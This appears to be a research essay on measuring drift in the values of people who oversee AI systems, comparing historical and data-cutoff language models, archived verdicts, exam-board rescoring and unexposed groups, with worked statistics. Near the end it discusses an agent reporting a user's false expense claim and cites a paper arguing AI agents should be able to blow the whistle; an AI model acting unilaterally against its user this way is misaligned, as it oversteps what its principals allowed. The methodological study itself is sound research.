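Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reason about how periods differ, rather than from models with no information about later events. Strong models could already identify their own weak answers 71% to 84% of the time, so they may well learn to correct them. That would help a student who wants to talk to a simulated Victorian, but a frozen reference should also stay the same when later writers change their view of a period. A current model's account of 2019 comes partly from what people have written about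 that year since then, so if today's writers revise their view of it, the next model's account will change too.

For measuring drift, talkie's modest lead in likelihood scoring matters more than its low score in free generation. The low score still matters to anyone who plans to rely on conversations with the model.

### talkie's verdicts and the early polls

Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, in *Time Machine Experiments* (September 2026), compared talkie's moral verdicts with what people told pollsters. They chose twelve questions from early Gallup polls and the General Social Survey, on subjects such as contraception, interracial marriage and married women's paid work. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence, for example "The death penalty for a person who has committed murder is". The model completed each sentence with a one-word verdict and then generated a reason. Its verdict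 on the death penalty was "justifiable", because murder "cannot be too severely punished".

The team collected 25 answers to each item and noted which way most of them leaned. On the eight Gallup items, talkie leaned the same way as the public on five. Coin tosses would match the public on at least five of eight about 36% of the time. The team also reports a result of five out of seven, which excludes abortion because the 1962 poll asked about a particular case and talkie's sentence was general. Coin tosses would match at least five of seven about 23% of the time.

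The polls are also later than talkie's training text, in some cases by more than thirty years. Where talkie's answers differ from the polls, talkie may be wrong about opinion in 1930, or opinion may have changed before Gallup asked. Yakura and colleagues accept this and treat the comparison as a check on the model's voice, not as a test against the opinion of its own time. Comparing only whether the poll and the model lean the same way also loses information. A poll with 51% approval would match a model that approves every time. Talkie's own answers on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children were mixed.

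### Does talking to the past change people?

In the main experiment in *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura and colleagues tested whether contact with talkie would weaken living people's belief that morality has declined. Earlier research had found that people tend to believe this, although survey ratings of contemporaries' morals have stayed about the same over the years.

The study randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talkie (121) or GPT-5.5 (119). Participants chatted with their model, guessed how it would complete four of the sentences, getting feedback after each guess, and then chatted again. Most sessions took around 22 minutes. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago. Perceived decline is the rating for today minus the rating for the past, so a negative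 number means that participants thought people valued these qualities less today.

In the talkie group, the score for the past 100 years rose from −0.80 to 0.07, so the perceived decline disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group, it rose only from −0.61 to −0.54. The average changes in the two groups differed by 0.79 points (95% interval, 0.44 to 1.15), calculated before rounding. Nearly all of the increase among people who had talked with talkie came from their rating of people 100 years ago, which fell from 5.49 to 4.66, while their rating of people today barely changed.

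The lower ratings don't show that talkie portrayed 1930 accurately, because a crude caricature would also have lowered them, perhaps by more. Participants who had talkie often asked about women's rights, race and homosexuality, topics on which they could expect shocking answers, and they may have let that impression affect their ratings of kindness and honesty. They also knew their model was historical, which alone could have affected their ratings. The perceived decline over the past 20 years shrank too, by 0.30 points more than in the GPT-5.5 group, though talkie has no information about that period. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people who lowered their rating of 1930 then adjusted their ratings of the years in between.

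Participants in the talkie group scored 1.10 points higher than the other group, on a seven-point scale, on whether the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present. They scored only 0.25 points higher (0.12 standard deviations) on whether it had made them reconsider their own values, a gap that chance could easily produce. The second result is more interesting for oversight because, if it holds up, overseers could consult a historical model without it shifting the standards they are trying to check. But with 240 people, an effect about three times as large would still fit the data, and the team measured the effect only minutes after a single session.

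Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments of this kind, and most apply equally to studies that use a model as a frozen reference.

| Requirement | What researchers need to establish | How it applies to talkie |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | Which texts the model learned from, whose views they contain, and how its answers compare with outside evidence | The polls are later than its cutoff, and five of eight matched |
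| Temporal integrity | That later material has not entered through any part of the finished system, including post-training and instructions | It has some knowledge of events after 1930, and Claude models took part in its post-training |
| Interaction specification | What participants saw, and whether the researchers' choices created the contrast they report | The team fixed the sentence completions in advance, but the conversations were live |
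| Comparative attribution | Which differences between the models, apart from the cutoff, could explain the result | GPT-5.5 also differs from it in size, style and ability |

The second requirement is harder to assess here because *Time Machine Experiments* describes the version of talkie it used as having no instruction tuning in one appendix and as instruction-tuned in another. The fourth is the hardest to meet because no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. The researchers note that talkie's modern twin would have been a closer comparison than GPT-5.5, and they propose a "century ladder" of models with staggered cutoffs, which would help separate the effect of the date from everything else. Finance researchers have built shorter series of this kind, with yearly cutoffs, but their models are still weak.

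### Predicting opinions about a pandemic

Models with recent cutoffs can be tested more strictly, because good surveys exist from the same years. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used the original GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, as a "cultural time capsule". GPT-3 answered questions about masks, vaccines and lockdowns in the voice of either a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, and the paper compared the answers with surveys from the pandemic. The simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones in 84% of cases.

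Kozlowski and colleagues give good reasons to have expected the opposite, though the result may seem easy to predict after years of argument about masks. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of contamination and a need for order. Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and some liberals had long distrusted vaccines. The researchers also collected more than 4,500 explanations from the simulated respondents. Much of the gap reflected differences over safety, freedom, and trust in government and scientists. People had argued about all of these well before 2020.

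This is the best evidence so far that a data-cutoff model can provide useful information about a question nobody had yet asked. But the evidence covers only which of two groups would be more cautious, not how many people in either group would wear a mask. Simply assuming that liberals favour government protection might have predicted the difference nearly as well.

A wrong prediction would also have been hard to interpret. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that a mismatch could reveal a moment when events or influential people changed opinion in ways earlier debate had not foreshadowed. It could equally mean that the model had misrepresented the opinions of 2019. The same ambiguity would affect any comparison between a 2021 model and the overseers of 2026.

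### Filling gaps in the General Social Survey

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee 2023, since revised) combined a language model with 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions from the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. The language model, Alpaca, turned the wording of each question into numbers. A smaller program then learned from the answers how each person tended to respond and how responses varied by year. It gave a probability that a person would agree for any combination of person, question and year.

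Kim and Lee then hid some of the answers and had the program predict them. When they hid the answers to a question for one year but kept them for others, the predicted share of people who agreed was within 5 percentage points of the real share 73.6% of the time. When they hid the answers for every year, only 17.5% of predictions came within 5 points, and only 34.3% came within 10.

Opinions usually change gradually, which makes the success with missing years less impressive. Across all the questions tested, the best simple trend lines had an average error of 3.0 points, slightly better than the program's 3.8. The program's advantage was clearest for questions the survey had asked only once or twice, which leave little or no data for a trend line.

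Kim and Lee also compared their predictions with a large archive of other American polls. In years when the General Social Survey had not asked a question, the predictions missed the other polls' results by 12.0 points on average. The General Social Survey's own results differed from other polls' by almost as much, 11.2 points on average, when both had asked the same question in the same year. Pollsters use different sampling methods, question wording and answer options, so anyone who compares a 2021 survey with a different organisation's survey from 2026 could find a change of that size even if nobody had changed their mind.

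Kim and Lee's method did worst on questions it had never seen, and answering new questions is how a data-cutoff model is supposed to improve on an archive. Using GPT-4o, a more powerful model, did not clearly help. Given each person's demographic details and ten related answers, GPT-4o correctly predicted 70.3% of individual answers to the unseen questions, compared with 67.2% for Kim and Lee's method, but it scored slightly lower on another measure of accuracy.

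### Too little variety, and too many stereotypes

Simulated respondents vary less than real ones. A model asked to answer as a member of some group tends to give the group's typical opinion, and Kim and Lee found that even their own method understated how much people within a group disagree. Yakura and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-5.5, which used the same word for its verdict on an item each time they asked.

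A model that always gives the most common answer could make opinion appear to have changed when it hasn't. Suppose 60% of people approved of something in 2021 and 60% still do in 2026. The model would approve every time, and a researcher who took its answers as a sample of 2021 opinion would report a fall of 40 points. Using the probability the model assigns to each answer, instead of collecting its answers, would help, but only if a probability of 60% corresponds to about 60% of people.

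Models also learn about groups partly from what outsiders wrote about them. A simulated conservative may be based partly on liberal commentary about conservatives, and vice versa. The imbalance is worse with old text. Benjamin Breen found on Res Obscura that talkie usually speaks as a well-off man by default. That man may also belong to the wrong period. In one answer Breen quotes, James Buchanan is president and Abraham Lincoln is expected to succeed him, which would place the answer in the winter of 1860 to 1861. A researcher could ask talkie to answer as a housemaid of 1930, but many of the housemaids in its training text are probably characters written by better-off people.

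Varnum acknowledges that surviving text favours the elite and suggests using what psychologists know about social class today to adjust the model's answers. That assumes class affected people's views in the past much as it does now, which is one of the questions a historical model was meant to help answer. Varnum's other suggestion, checking the answers against independent historical records, is safer but works only where such records exist.

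Small changes in wording or in the order of the answer options can also change a model's response. When Yakura and colleagues began a sentence with "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", talkie completed it as if it were about childbirth, and they had to add the word "deliberately". When a sentence began with how much a government spends on poor relief, talkie completed it with words like "large" instead of a moral verdict. People react to wording too, but someone who misunderstands a question may hesitate or ask what it means, while talkie just completed the sentence. Researchers can at least try many versions of a question on a model with little effort, and should distrust any result that appears with only one.

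### Correcting a model with real answers

Recent work is more cautious about replacing people with models, though the idea still has supporters. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) points out that surveys have faults too, including their cost and the bias introduced when some people refuse to answer. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology thinks simulated samples may be useful for generating hypotheses and testing assumptions but are "no substitute for listening to real populations".

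Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) examine when simulated participants can support valid conclusions about people. Researchers commonly adjust the instructions or retrain the model in the hope of making its answers interchangeable with people's, an approach the paper describes as heuristic. This is a problem for a frozen reference because a model's answers can look right on the questions researchers checked and still be wrong on others.

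*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) warns that the bias in simulated answers can be arbitrary and hard to audit, and proposes measuring it directly. Researchers predict answers for a very large group of people and also survey a smaller random sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average prediction for the large group + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample.

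For example, the model might predict that 70% of the large group approve. If it predicted 72% approval in the random sample but only 60% of those surveyed approved, it overestimated by 12 points, so the corrected estimate for the large group is 58%. The random sample corrects the model's average error, whatever caused it, and the predictions make the estimate more precise than the small survey alone would be.

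Researchers could correct a model's answer for 2021 on any question that a survey asked that year, though they would then already have the real answers. For a question nobody asked, such as how people would judge a chatbot that impersonates a dead relative, they would need to interview people as they were in 2021. Since that is impossible, the model's answer would have to stand uncorrected. If the model were as accurate as Kim and Lee's predictions for unseen questions, its answers would be more than 10 points off about two times in three.

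## How would drift be measured against a frozen reference?

For cases that people judged before AI was widespread, researchers can take the verdicts from an archive instead of estimating them with a model. They can then ask today's overseers to judge the same cases without seeing the old verdicts, and compare the two sets of answers. A case reused this way is usually called an anchor item.

Small differences in procedure can look like changes in values. Researchers should therefore draw the cases at random, keep the original wording and answer options, and mix the cases into overseers' ordinary work so that nobody treats them as a test. They should also decide in advance how large a change would count as drift. They would then repeat the exercise regularly, perhaps once a year, reusing some cases every time and holding others back for later rounds. Reused cases make the rounds easy to compare,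 but overseers may remember them. If reused and fresh cases give different results, memory is a likely reason.

Overseers could also get the old verdicts from a chatbot. The Reddit disputes in Scruples have been public for years, so developers may have trained current models on both the cases and the comments. An overseer who asks such a model for its opinion could get the archived verdict back, which would hide any drift. But a test that bans chatbots would miss short-lived shifts like those in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could instead let a randomly chosen half of the overseers use their normal tools while the rest work alone. The difference between the halves estimates the tools' immediate effect, and the half working alone shows which shifts last without them.

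### What exam boards already do

Exam boards have a similar problem when they reuse a question that people mark. If the average score rises, either the pupils have improved or the markers have become more lenient. To find out which, boards have current markers rescore a sample of old answers, which is called trend scoring.

The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which tests pupils in dozens of countries every four years, routinely has markers rescore old answers to check whether scoring has drifted. Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*, explain that the organisers keep the scoring guide for a reused question exactly as it was. Software gives each country's markers 200 old answers per question along with their normal work. Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data*, report that the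 2023 markers gave old answers exactly the same score as the 2019 markers had 88% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the subject and grade. Two 2023 markers scoring the same answer agreed 94% to 97% of the time.

The second range matters because two markers never agree perfectly, even in the same week. Standards seem to have moved only if agreement across years falls below that normal level. NCES, the US government's centre for education statistics, applies the same rule to its national tests, where agreement across years should be about as high as agreement between markers was in the earlier year. By that rule, TIMSS marking was nearly stable, though an average of 88% leaves room for some change. Some of the shortfall may also come from the choice of questions, because the comparison across years used 19 questions and the one within 2023 used all those that people marked.

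The expected level of agreement depends on the task. NCES expects close to 100% on a simple mathematics question but accepts 60% on a piece of writing with six possible scores. Moral verdicts are probably closer to the writing task. The method can also span gaps longer than four years. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers answers to reading questions from 2012 that markers scored again in 2020.

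Agreement rates don't show the direction of a change. If new markers raise 6% of the old scores by a point and lower another 6% by a point, agreement is 88% and the average stays the same. If they raise 12% by a point, agreement is still 88%, but the marking has become more lenient. Researchers therefore need to measure the average change as well. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others over time. The combined effect on pupils' scores was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

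These results are encouraging, but exam markers work from a fixed guide that sets out what earns a point. Overseers of AI systems usually have a written policy that the developer revises, as well as their own sense of what is acceptable. If they approve something in 2026 that raters rejected in 2022, that may only be because the new policy allows it. Researchers could ask some overseers to apply the 2022 policy and others to judge without any policy. The first group would show whether people now read the same rules differently, and the second whether their own standards have changed.

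### Too few cases, or the wrong ones

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress set pupils the same writing tasks in six rounds from 1984 to 1996. Gary Phillips, then acting head of NCES, told Education Week (2000) that he had lost confidence in the results because the trend rested on only five or six tasks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nationwide Writing Skills Test Deemed Unreliable*, eighth-graders' scores had jumped in 1992 and then drifted down again, which puzzled people at the time. Testing more pupils would not have solved the problem, because a quirk in one task could still move the whole trend. Similarly, having a thousand overseers judge the same six dilemmas would measure their views on those dilemmas precisely but their general values poorly.

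The same programme tried another design for a separate score of how fluently pupils wrote. In NCES's *NAEP 1996 Trends in Writing* (1999), markers received essays from all the years in random order and scored them on one scale. A change in standards between years cannot distort this comparison, because the same markers judged the old and new essays together. For AI oversight, the equivalent would be to mix chatbot answers from 2022 with current ones and have today's overseers rate them all. This would show whether the systems' conduct had improved by today's standards, but only the old verdicts can show whether those standards had moved.

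Even a large set of cases can mislead if researchers choose them by their old verdicts. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example in which new markers score half the answers 1 and half 2, whatever the original score was. If 90 of the 100 chosen answers originally got a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the new markers look strict. If 80 originally got a 1, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and the same markers look lenient. Real markers agree far more often than this, but any inconsistency between them has a smaller effect of the same kind.

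A researcher who wants a clear test of whether values have changed might pick cases that nearly everyone condemned in 2021. Some of those verdicts were harsh partly by chance, so new judges would probably be milder even if nobody's standards had changed. Choosing cases at random avoids the problem. When that isn't possible, Donoghue and Sgammato recommend using answers that two people scored on the first occasion. Researchers take all the answers that got a given score from the first person and compare the new scores with the second person's. In an archive with many verdicts per case, such as Scruples, researchers can similarly choose cases using half of the original votes and take the baseline from the other half.

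### What the observed change is made of

Suppose the cases are well chosen and approval has still fallen. Several things could have contributed, and their effects add up:

observed change = effect of AI + background change + change in what the question means + difference in who is asked + noise.

The third term is easy to overlook. A case from 2019 might describe a busy manager who has an assistant write a condolence letter to an employee's widow. Readers then would have pictured a secretary, but many today will picture a chatbot. If more of today's readers disapprove, they may be judging a different act by the same standard.

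The people giving the verdicts may differ too. The archived verdicts may have come from paid raters recruited online, while today's overseers may be employees of an AI company. Weighting can correct for recorded differences such as age and education, but not for unrecorded ones. Such differences may partly explain why different organisations' polls disagreed so much in Kim and Lee's comparison.

A frozen reference gives only the total on the left of the equation. An 8-point fall could come entirely from AI, entirely from background change, or from a 12-point fall caused by AI and partly offset by background change. A result of zero could come from two large changes that cancel out. Adding more archived judgments reduces the noise but does not separate the other four terms.

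Researchers can reduce some of these terms. Asking the original raters again, if they can still be found, removes most of the difference in who is asked. Having overseers describe what they pictured would reveal changes in meaning. An archive with verdicts from several earlier years shows how fast opinion was already moving. Researchers could extend that trend to the present, but they would have to assume, as in the estimate of AI use in astronomy papers, that it would have continued without AI.

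An unexposed group offers a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask both groups about the same cases today and subtract:

AI users − unexposed people = effect of AI + other differences between the groups + noise.

Background change cancels out if it affected both groups equally. So does a change in the question's meaning if both groups now read it the same way, though people who never use chatbots may still picture a secretary. The result will understate AI's effect if AI has also influenced the unexposed group through other people and the media.

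### A worked example

Suppose 62% of the judgments in an archive approved of the conduct in a set of cases. Today, approval of the same cases is 54% among AI users and 57% among unexposed people. Each of the three percentages comes from 1,000 independent judgments. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two of them is

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ),

where each *p* is a share who approve and each *n* is a number of judgments. For the archive and the AI users, this gives 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46/1,000), or about 4.3 percentage points.

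| Comparison | Difference | Margin | What it includes, besides noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive and AI users | 8 points | 4.3 | All four terms |
| Archive and unexposed people | 5 points | 4.3 | Background change, change in meaning, who is asked, and any indirect effect of AI |
| Unexposed people and AI users | 3 points | 4.4 | Effect of using AI, and other differences between the groups |

The 8-point fall is too large to put down to chance. The 3-point gap, however, is smaller than its margin of error, so it doesn't show that AI caused 3 points of the fall and other changes caused 5. The data are consistent with a true gap anywhere from 7.4 points in the same direction to 1.4 points in the other, so AI use might account for almost all of the fall or none of it.

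A larger study could settle this. The number of judgments each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.03² ≈ 4,300.

With only 1,000 in each group, the chance of detecting it is about 27%, so most studies of that size would find no clear effect of AI even if there was one. A developer could then cite those studies as reassurance. Reporting the whole range, from −1.4 to 7.4, would make them harder to use that way.

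In practice, the judgments would not be independent, because each person would judge several cases, and a person who is strict about one tends to be strict about others. If each person judges *m* cases and the correlation between two of their judgments is *ρ*, researchers need about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many judgments. With 20 cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each group would have to supply about 12,500 judgments from about 620 people. A large AI company could probably find that many overseers, but finding as many comparable people who don't use AI would be much harder.

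### Rating the same idea twice

Few researchers have used anchor items to study people who judge AI output. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) did so in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, with 63 researchers at Duke University. Each participant rated seven research ideas in their own field in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas in each round were AI-generated. The other, a human-written idea based on a recent paper, appeared in both rounds without warning.

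Participants were not very consistent. The reliability of their overall ratings for the repeated idea was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating both times. The typical error in a single rating was about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. One person's rating would therefore have to change by more than

1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

before researchers could be confident that the person had really changed their mind. A single anchor item is thus almost useless for checking whether a particular overseer has drifted. Averages over many people are more informative, but here too the result was unclear. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so the rise was not statistically significant. The title of the paper is more confident than this result allows. The study shows that individual ratings are inconsistent, but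 it doesn't establish that the participants' standards moved together.

Between the rounds, the team tuned an AI system to predict the first set of ratings, then used it to choose the second round's AI-generated ideas from the same pool as before. The newly chosen ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the idea repeated in both rounds gained even more. After subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea, the team found a loss of 0.16 points. Without that correction, many developers would report the 0.29-point gain as an improvement.

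The apparent gain vanished, but the tuning may still have worked. The interval for the corrected result runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes a true gain of 0.29. The correction adds a lot of noise because it relies on one repeated rating per person. Nearly half of the ideas in the second round had also appeared in the first, which left less room for improvement. Without these ideas, the gain was 0.57 before the correction and 0.12 after it, and the corrected gain was still indistinguishable from zero.

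The team could not tell why the ratings of the repeated idea rose. Participants may have become more used to the rating scales or recognised the idea. They rated the AI-generated ideas well below the human-written ones, so reading a dozen weaker ideas may have made the repeated one look better. That would be a small case of AI output changing people's standards, but the study had no group that saw only human ideas for comparison. Participants did not detectably change how much importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

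Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items every time developers update a system using human ratings. They used only one per person because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes. If each person had rated ten repeated ideas, the margin of error for the average change could have fallen from about 0.57 points to about 0.18, assuming independent errors, which would have been small enough to distinguish a rise of 0.44 from no change. Developers who collect ratings continuously could spread the repeated items over many sessions.

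### When a model takes the archive's place

A data-cutoff model is most useful for questions the archive doesn't cover. Suppose researchers test one on the archived cases from the worked example, and it estimates approval at 66% when the real figure was 62%. With only the model, they would report a 12-point fall instead of an 8-point one, and a third of the apparent drift would be the model's error.

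For those archived cases, they can subtract 4 points or, better, use the archive itself. Testing organisations make a similar correction. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes adjusting scores on a reused question by the average difference between the earlier and later markers. But that adjustment applies to the same question where the difference was found.

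Using the 4-point correction for a new question assumes that the model makes the same error on every kind of question. Suppose half of the archived cases concern privacy and half concern flattery. The model might put approval 14 points too high on the privacy cases and 6 points too low on the flattery cases, for an average error of 4 points too high. For a new question about flattery, subtracting 4 points would turn an error of 6 points into one of 10. For a question about whether a chatbot may impersonate a dead relative, nobody knows whether it is more like the privacy cases, the flattery cases, or neither.

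The spread of the model's errors is therefore more important than their average. If researchers have checked the model on *k* questions and its errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the margin for one new question is roughly

1.96 × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*).

With 40 questions and a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin is about 20 points, far too wide to detect an 8-point change. Checking another thousand questions would barely help, because the 1 under the square root would remain. Researchers could narrow the margin by averaging many new questions, if the errors are independent. Even the 20-point margin assumes that the new questions are like the ones already checked, but the questions that matter most for AI oversight often concern situations that hardly anyone had written about before the cutoff.

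### Matched pairs of models

A model's answers depend on its training text, size, design and training method. If researchers compare a small data-cutoff model with a large current chatbot, any of these could explain a difference. A matched pair is two models that are as alike as possible, except that one was trained on old text and the other on recent text. If they answer differently, the texts are most likely the cause, though the random numbers used at the start of training can also make a small difference. Training each model several times would show how large that difference is.

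talkie and its modern twin are the best-known pair. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the makers' page for the models, their training also used the same amount of computing. But talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, and when Levine and colleagues removed questions that made no sense from the viewpoint of 1930, the gap on knowledge tests only halved. They suspect that badly transcribed pages and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. If half of a gap in factual knowledge has nothing to do with the cutoff, a gap in moral judgment could also come largely from the kind of text.

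Both models in a pair also need the same post-training, or none. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets, one of real chatbot conversations and one of artificial instructions, and asked them about contested topics during training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and the team measured how much the average probability of each stance changed. On immigration, the real conversations raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The artificial instructions raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of support by 0.15. A matched pair with different post-training could therefore disagree about immigration even if their original texts had taught them the same views. Because talkie's twin is available only as a base model,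 the fair comparison is with talkie's base model.

A better pair of models for studying the effect of AI would be trained on text from 2021 and 2026, taken from the same websites and filtered the same way. A third model, trained on text from 2016, would show how much the answers changed over five years before ChatGPT. But the 2026 text would include a lot of AI writing, which nobody can filter out reliably. A difference between the models would show that the text on those websites had changed, but it wouldn't show that the people who judge AI systems had changed.

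A matched pair might still help with new questions, because researchers can check the recent model against living people. In the worked example, suppose the recent model's estimate of approval is 63%, but actual approval among today's AI users is 54%, so the estimate is 9 points too high. If the old model's estimate of 66% is also 9 points too high, then approval used to be 57% and has since fallen by 3 points.

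This would be wrong, because the archive shows that real approval was 62%. The old model was therefore only 4 points too high, and the matched pair would miss 5 of the 8 points of change. Before relying on this method for a new question, researchers should check whether the two models make similar errors on each archived case, since matching averages could again hide large differences in opposite directions.

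## What can living people without AI exposure do that a frozen record cannot?

Living people who don't use AI can answer questions that nobody asked before ChatGPT, which neither an archive nor a data-cutoff model can do reliably. But their answers reflect their views today, so the best baseline depends on its purpose.

One example illustrates most of the differences between living people and a frozen record. Suppose a company gives its staff an AI agent that books travel and files expense claims, and a salesperson tells it to enter a $40 family dinner as a meal with a client. Before ChatGPT, pollsters had little reason to ask whether the agent should report this to the employer, because hardly anyone had an assistant of this kind.

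### Older cases that resemble it

Archives do contain judgments about people in similar positions. A secretary who noticed the false claim might have felt loyal to the salesperson, whose letters they typed, or to the company that paid them both. A lawyer could not have helped with the claim but, under the American Bar Association's model rules, would normally have had to keep a client's $40 lie confidential. If the lawyer worked for the company, the company was the client, and the salesperson could not expect the same confidentiality. A friend who heard about the dinner would probably have let it go.

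Under any of these comparisons, the agent has little excuse for filing the claim, so an archive comes close to settling that part of the question. The comparisons differ on whether it should report the claim, and the archive doesn't show which one people would have thought closest. The agent also differs from all of them in two ways that might matter. It could check every claim in the company, and one decision by its developer would apply to thousands of employees, whereas a secretary who overlooked a dinner made an exception for one person.

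Older ideas about whistleblowing don't fit well either. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) argues that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle. It borrows a definition in which a person discloses non-trivial wrongdoing to an outside body that could correct it. The agent is not a person, $40 is arguably trivial, and the employer is not an outside body.

The comparisons also conflict over far graver matters. The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) discusses a man who asked ChatGPT for help before a bombing in Las Vegas. A chatbot resembles both a therapist and an email service. Since a California court ruling in 1976, therapists in many American states have had a duty to protect people whom a patient threatens. But privacy laws from the early days of email generally stop technology companies from revealing what users write.

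### When does a model extend earlier judgment, and when does it invent?

A data-cutoff model will answer a moral question even if nobody had answered it before the cutoff. For example, given "For an AI agent to report its user's false expense claim to the employer is", it assigns probabilities to "right" and "wrong". This isn't always a defect. People in 2021 already condemned forgery regardless of who committed it, so a model that rated an agent forging its user's signature as "wrong" would be applying a settled judgment to a new case. But the answer is invented if it depends on something people had not yet formed a view about, such as whether an assistant should put the employer who pays for it or the employee who uses it first.

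Researchers could test how much the model's answer depends on the prompt's description by changing that description. Suppose the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.8 when the prompt compares the agent to a lawyer, and 0.3 when it compares the agent to a secretary. The answer then depends mostly on the comparison, which the researcher chose. If the probability stays near 0.8 whatever the comparison and wording, it more likely reflects something widespread in the training text.

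But a stable answer can still be wrong. The research blog post *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves and compared people's answers with 21 sets of answers generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples became good at reproducing their own answers over time, but not equally good at reproducing people's.

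The test therefore also needs questions that were once new and that people have since answered. Kim and Lee came close to this when they hid every answer to a survey question and had their program predict them. But similar questions may have remained in the data, which would make the task easier than predicting answers to a truly new question. Researchers could instead take a model with a cutoff at the end of 2016 and ask it about matters that pollsters first raised between 2017 and 2021. They would measure how stable each answer was when the descriptions changed, then compare it with the real poll. If the stable answers were much more accurate than the unstable ones, stability would be a reasonable sign that a 2021 model's verdict on the expense claim was a fair extension. If both were equally far off, there would be no good reason to trust either.

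Results from simulated surveys so far are not encouraging. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that simulated respondents matched the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that result. Pew's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) also found poor estimates of public opinion, especially for Republicans and Black adults. Its companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. A minor question about expense claims is much more like the questions these systems got wrong than the ones they got right.

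Kim and Lee also suggest using predictions to help survey designers find the questions whose answers a model predicts badly, and spend their limited interview time on those. This may be the best use of a data-cutoff model for new questions too. If the model's answer about the expense claim reverses when the description changes, that question should go to living people.

### Putting the question to people

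Before answering, a person can ask whether the salesperson knew the agent might report such things, or how often the agent mistakes a real client dinner for a family one. They may also reject the choices offered and suggest that the agent refuse the claim, explain why, and go to the employer only if the salesperson tries again. Researchers get neither questions nor alternatives from a model that completes a sentence with one word.

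People do attach such conditions when asked about AI agents. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* found that people want agents to ask for consent, explain their reasoning and make mistakes easy to undo. Among people who use AI daily at work, 94% want a person to step in when the AI makes an error. Those respondents are too exposed to AI to serve as the unexposed baseline, but nothing suggests that people without AI exposure would be less able to think of conditions.

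A model can take in new facts too, up to a point. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that fills in surveys. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) reports that the program could read a short made-up scenario and correctly answer questions about the details. But it ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model far more capable than the data-cutoff models released so far. A model also has only the new facts that the researcher puts in the prompt, while a person can doubt them and look elsewhere.

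Teaching people without AI exposure about AI may itself expose them. Someone who spends a week using the agent will understand the case better but no longer belongs in the comparison group. A briefing written by people, with a recorded demonstration, would teach them less but keep them in the group.

Reasons are harder to compare than verdicts. One answer from Westwood's program came with the explanation "I'm a grandmother age 88 and I had three children", a life made up to fit the age and sex that Westwood's software had assigned it. People make up reasons too. In a Swedish experiment published in 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly reversed some of the moral opinions that people had just marked on a form, and many participants then argued for the opposite of what they had chosen.

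An interviewer should therefore test a reason before relying on it. If someone objects to the agent's report because the salesperson had no warning, the interviewer can ask about a company that did warn its staff. If the person's verdict changes, the reason probably mattered to them. Researchers can run the same check on a model thousands of times, but the model's answers don't come from a person who holds the view it describes.

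People can also work out a position together. In September 2019, more than 500 American voters, chosen to represent the electorate, spent a weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, health care and other issues, and many changed their minds. A researcher could have several copies of a model debate the expense claim, but they would all draw on the same training text, and none would have a job to lose or a company to run. Since discussion changes people's views, members of an unexposed group should each record a verdict before they talk, and researchers should compare those verdicts with the archive and with AI users' verdicts.

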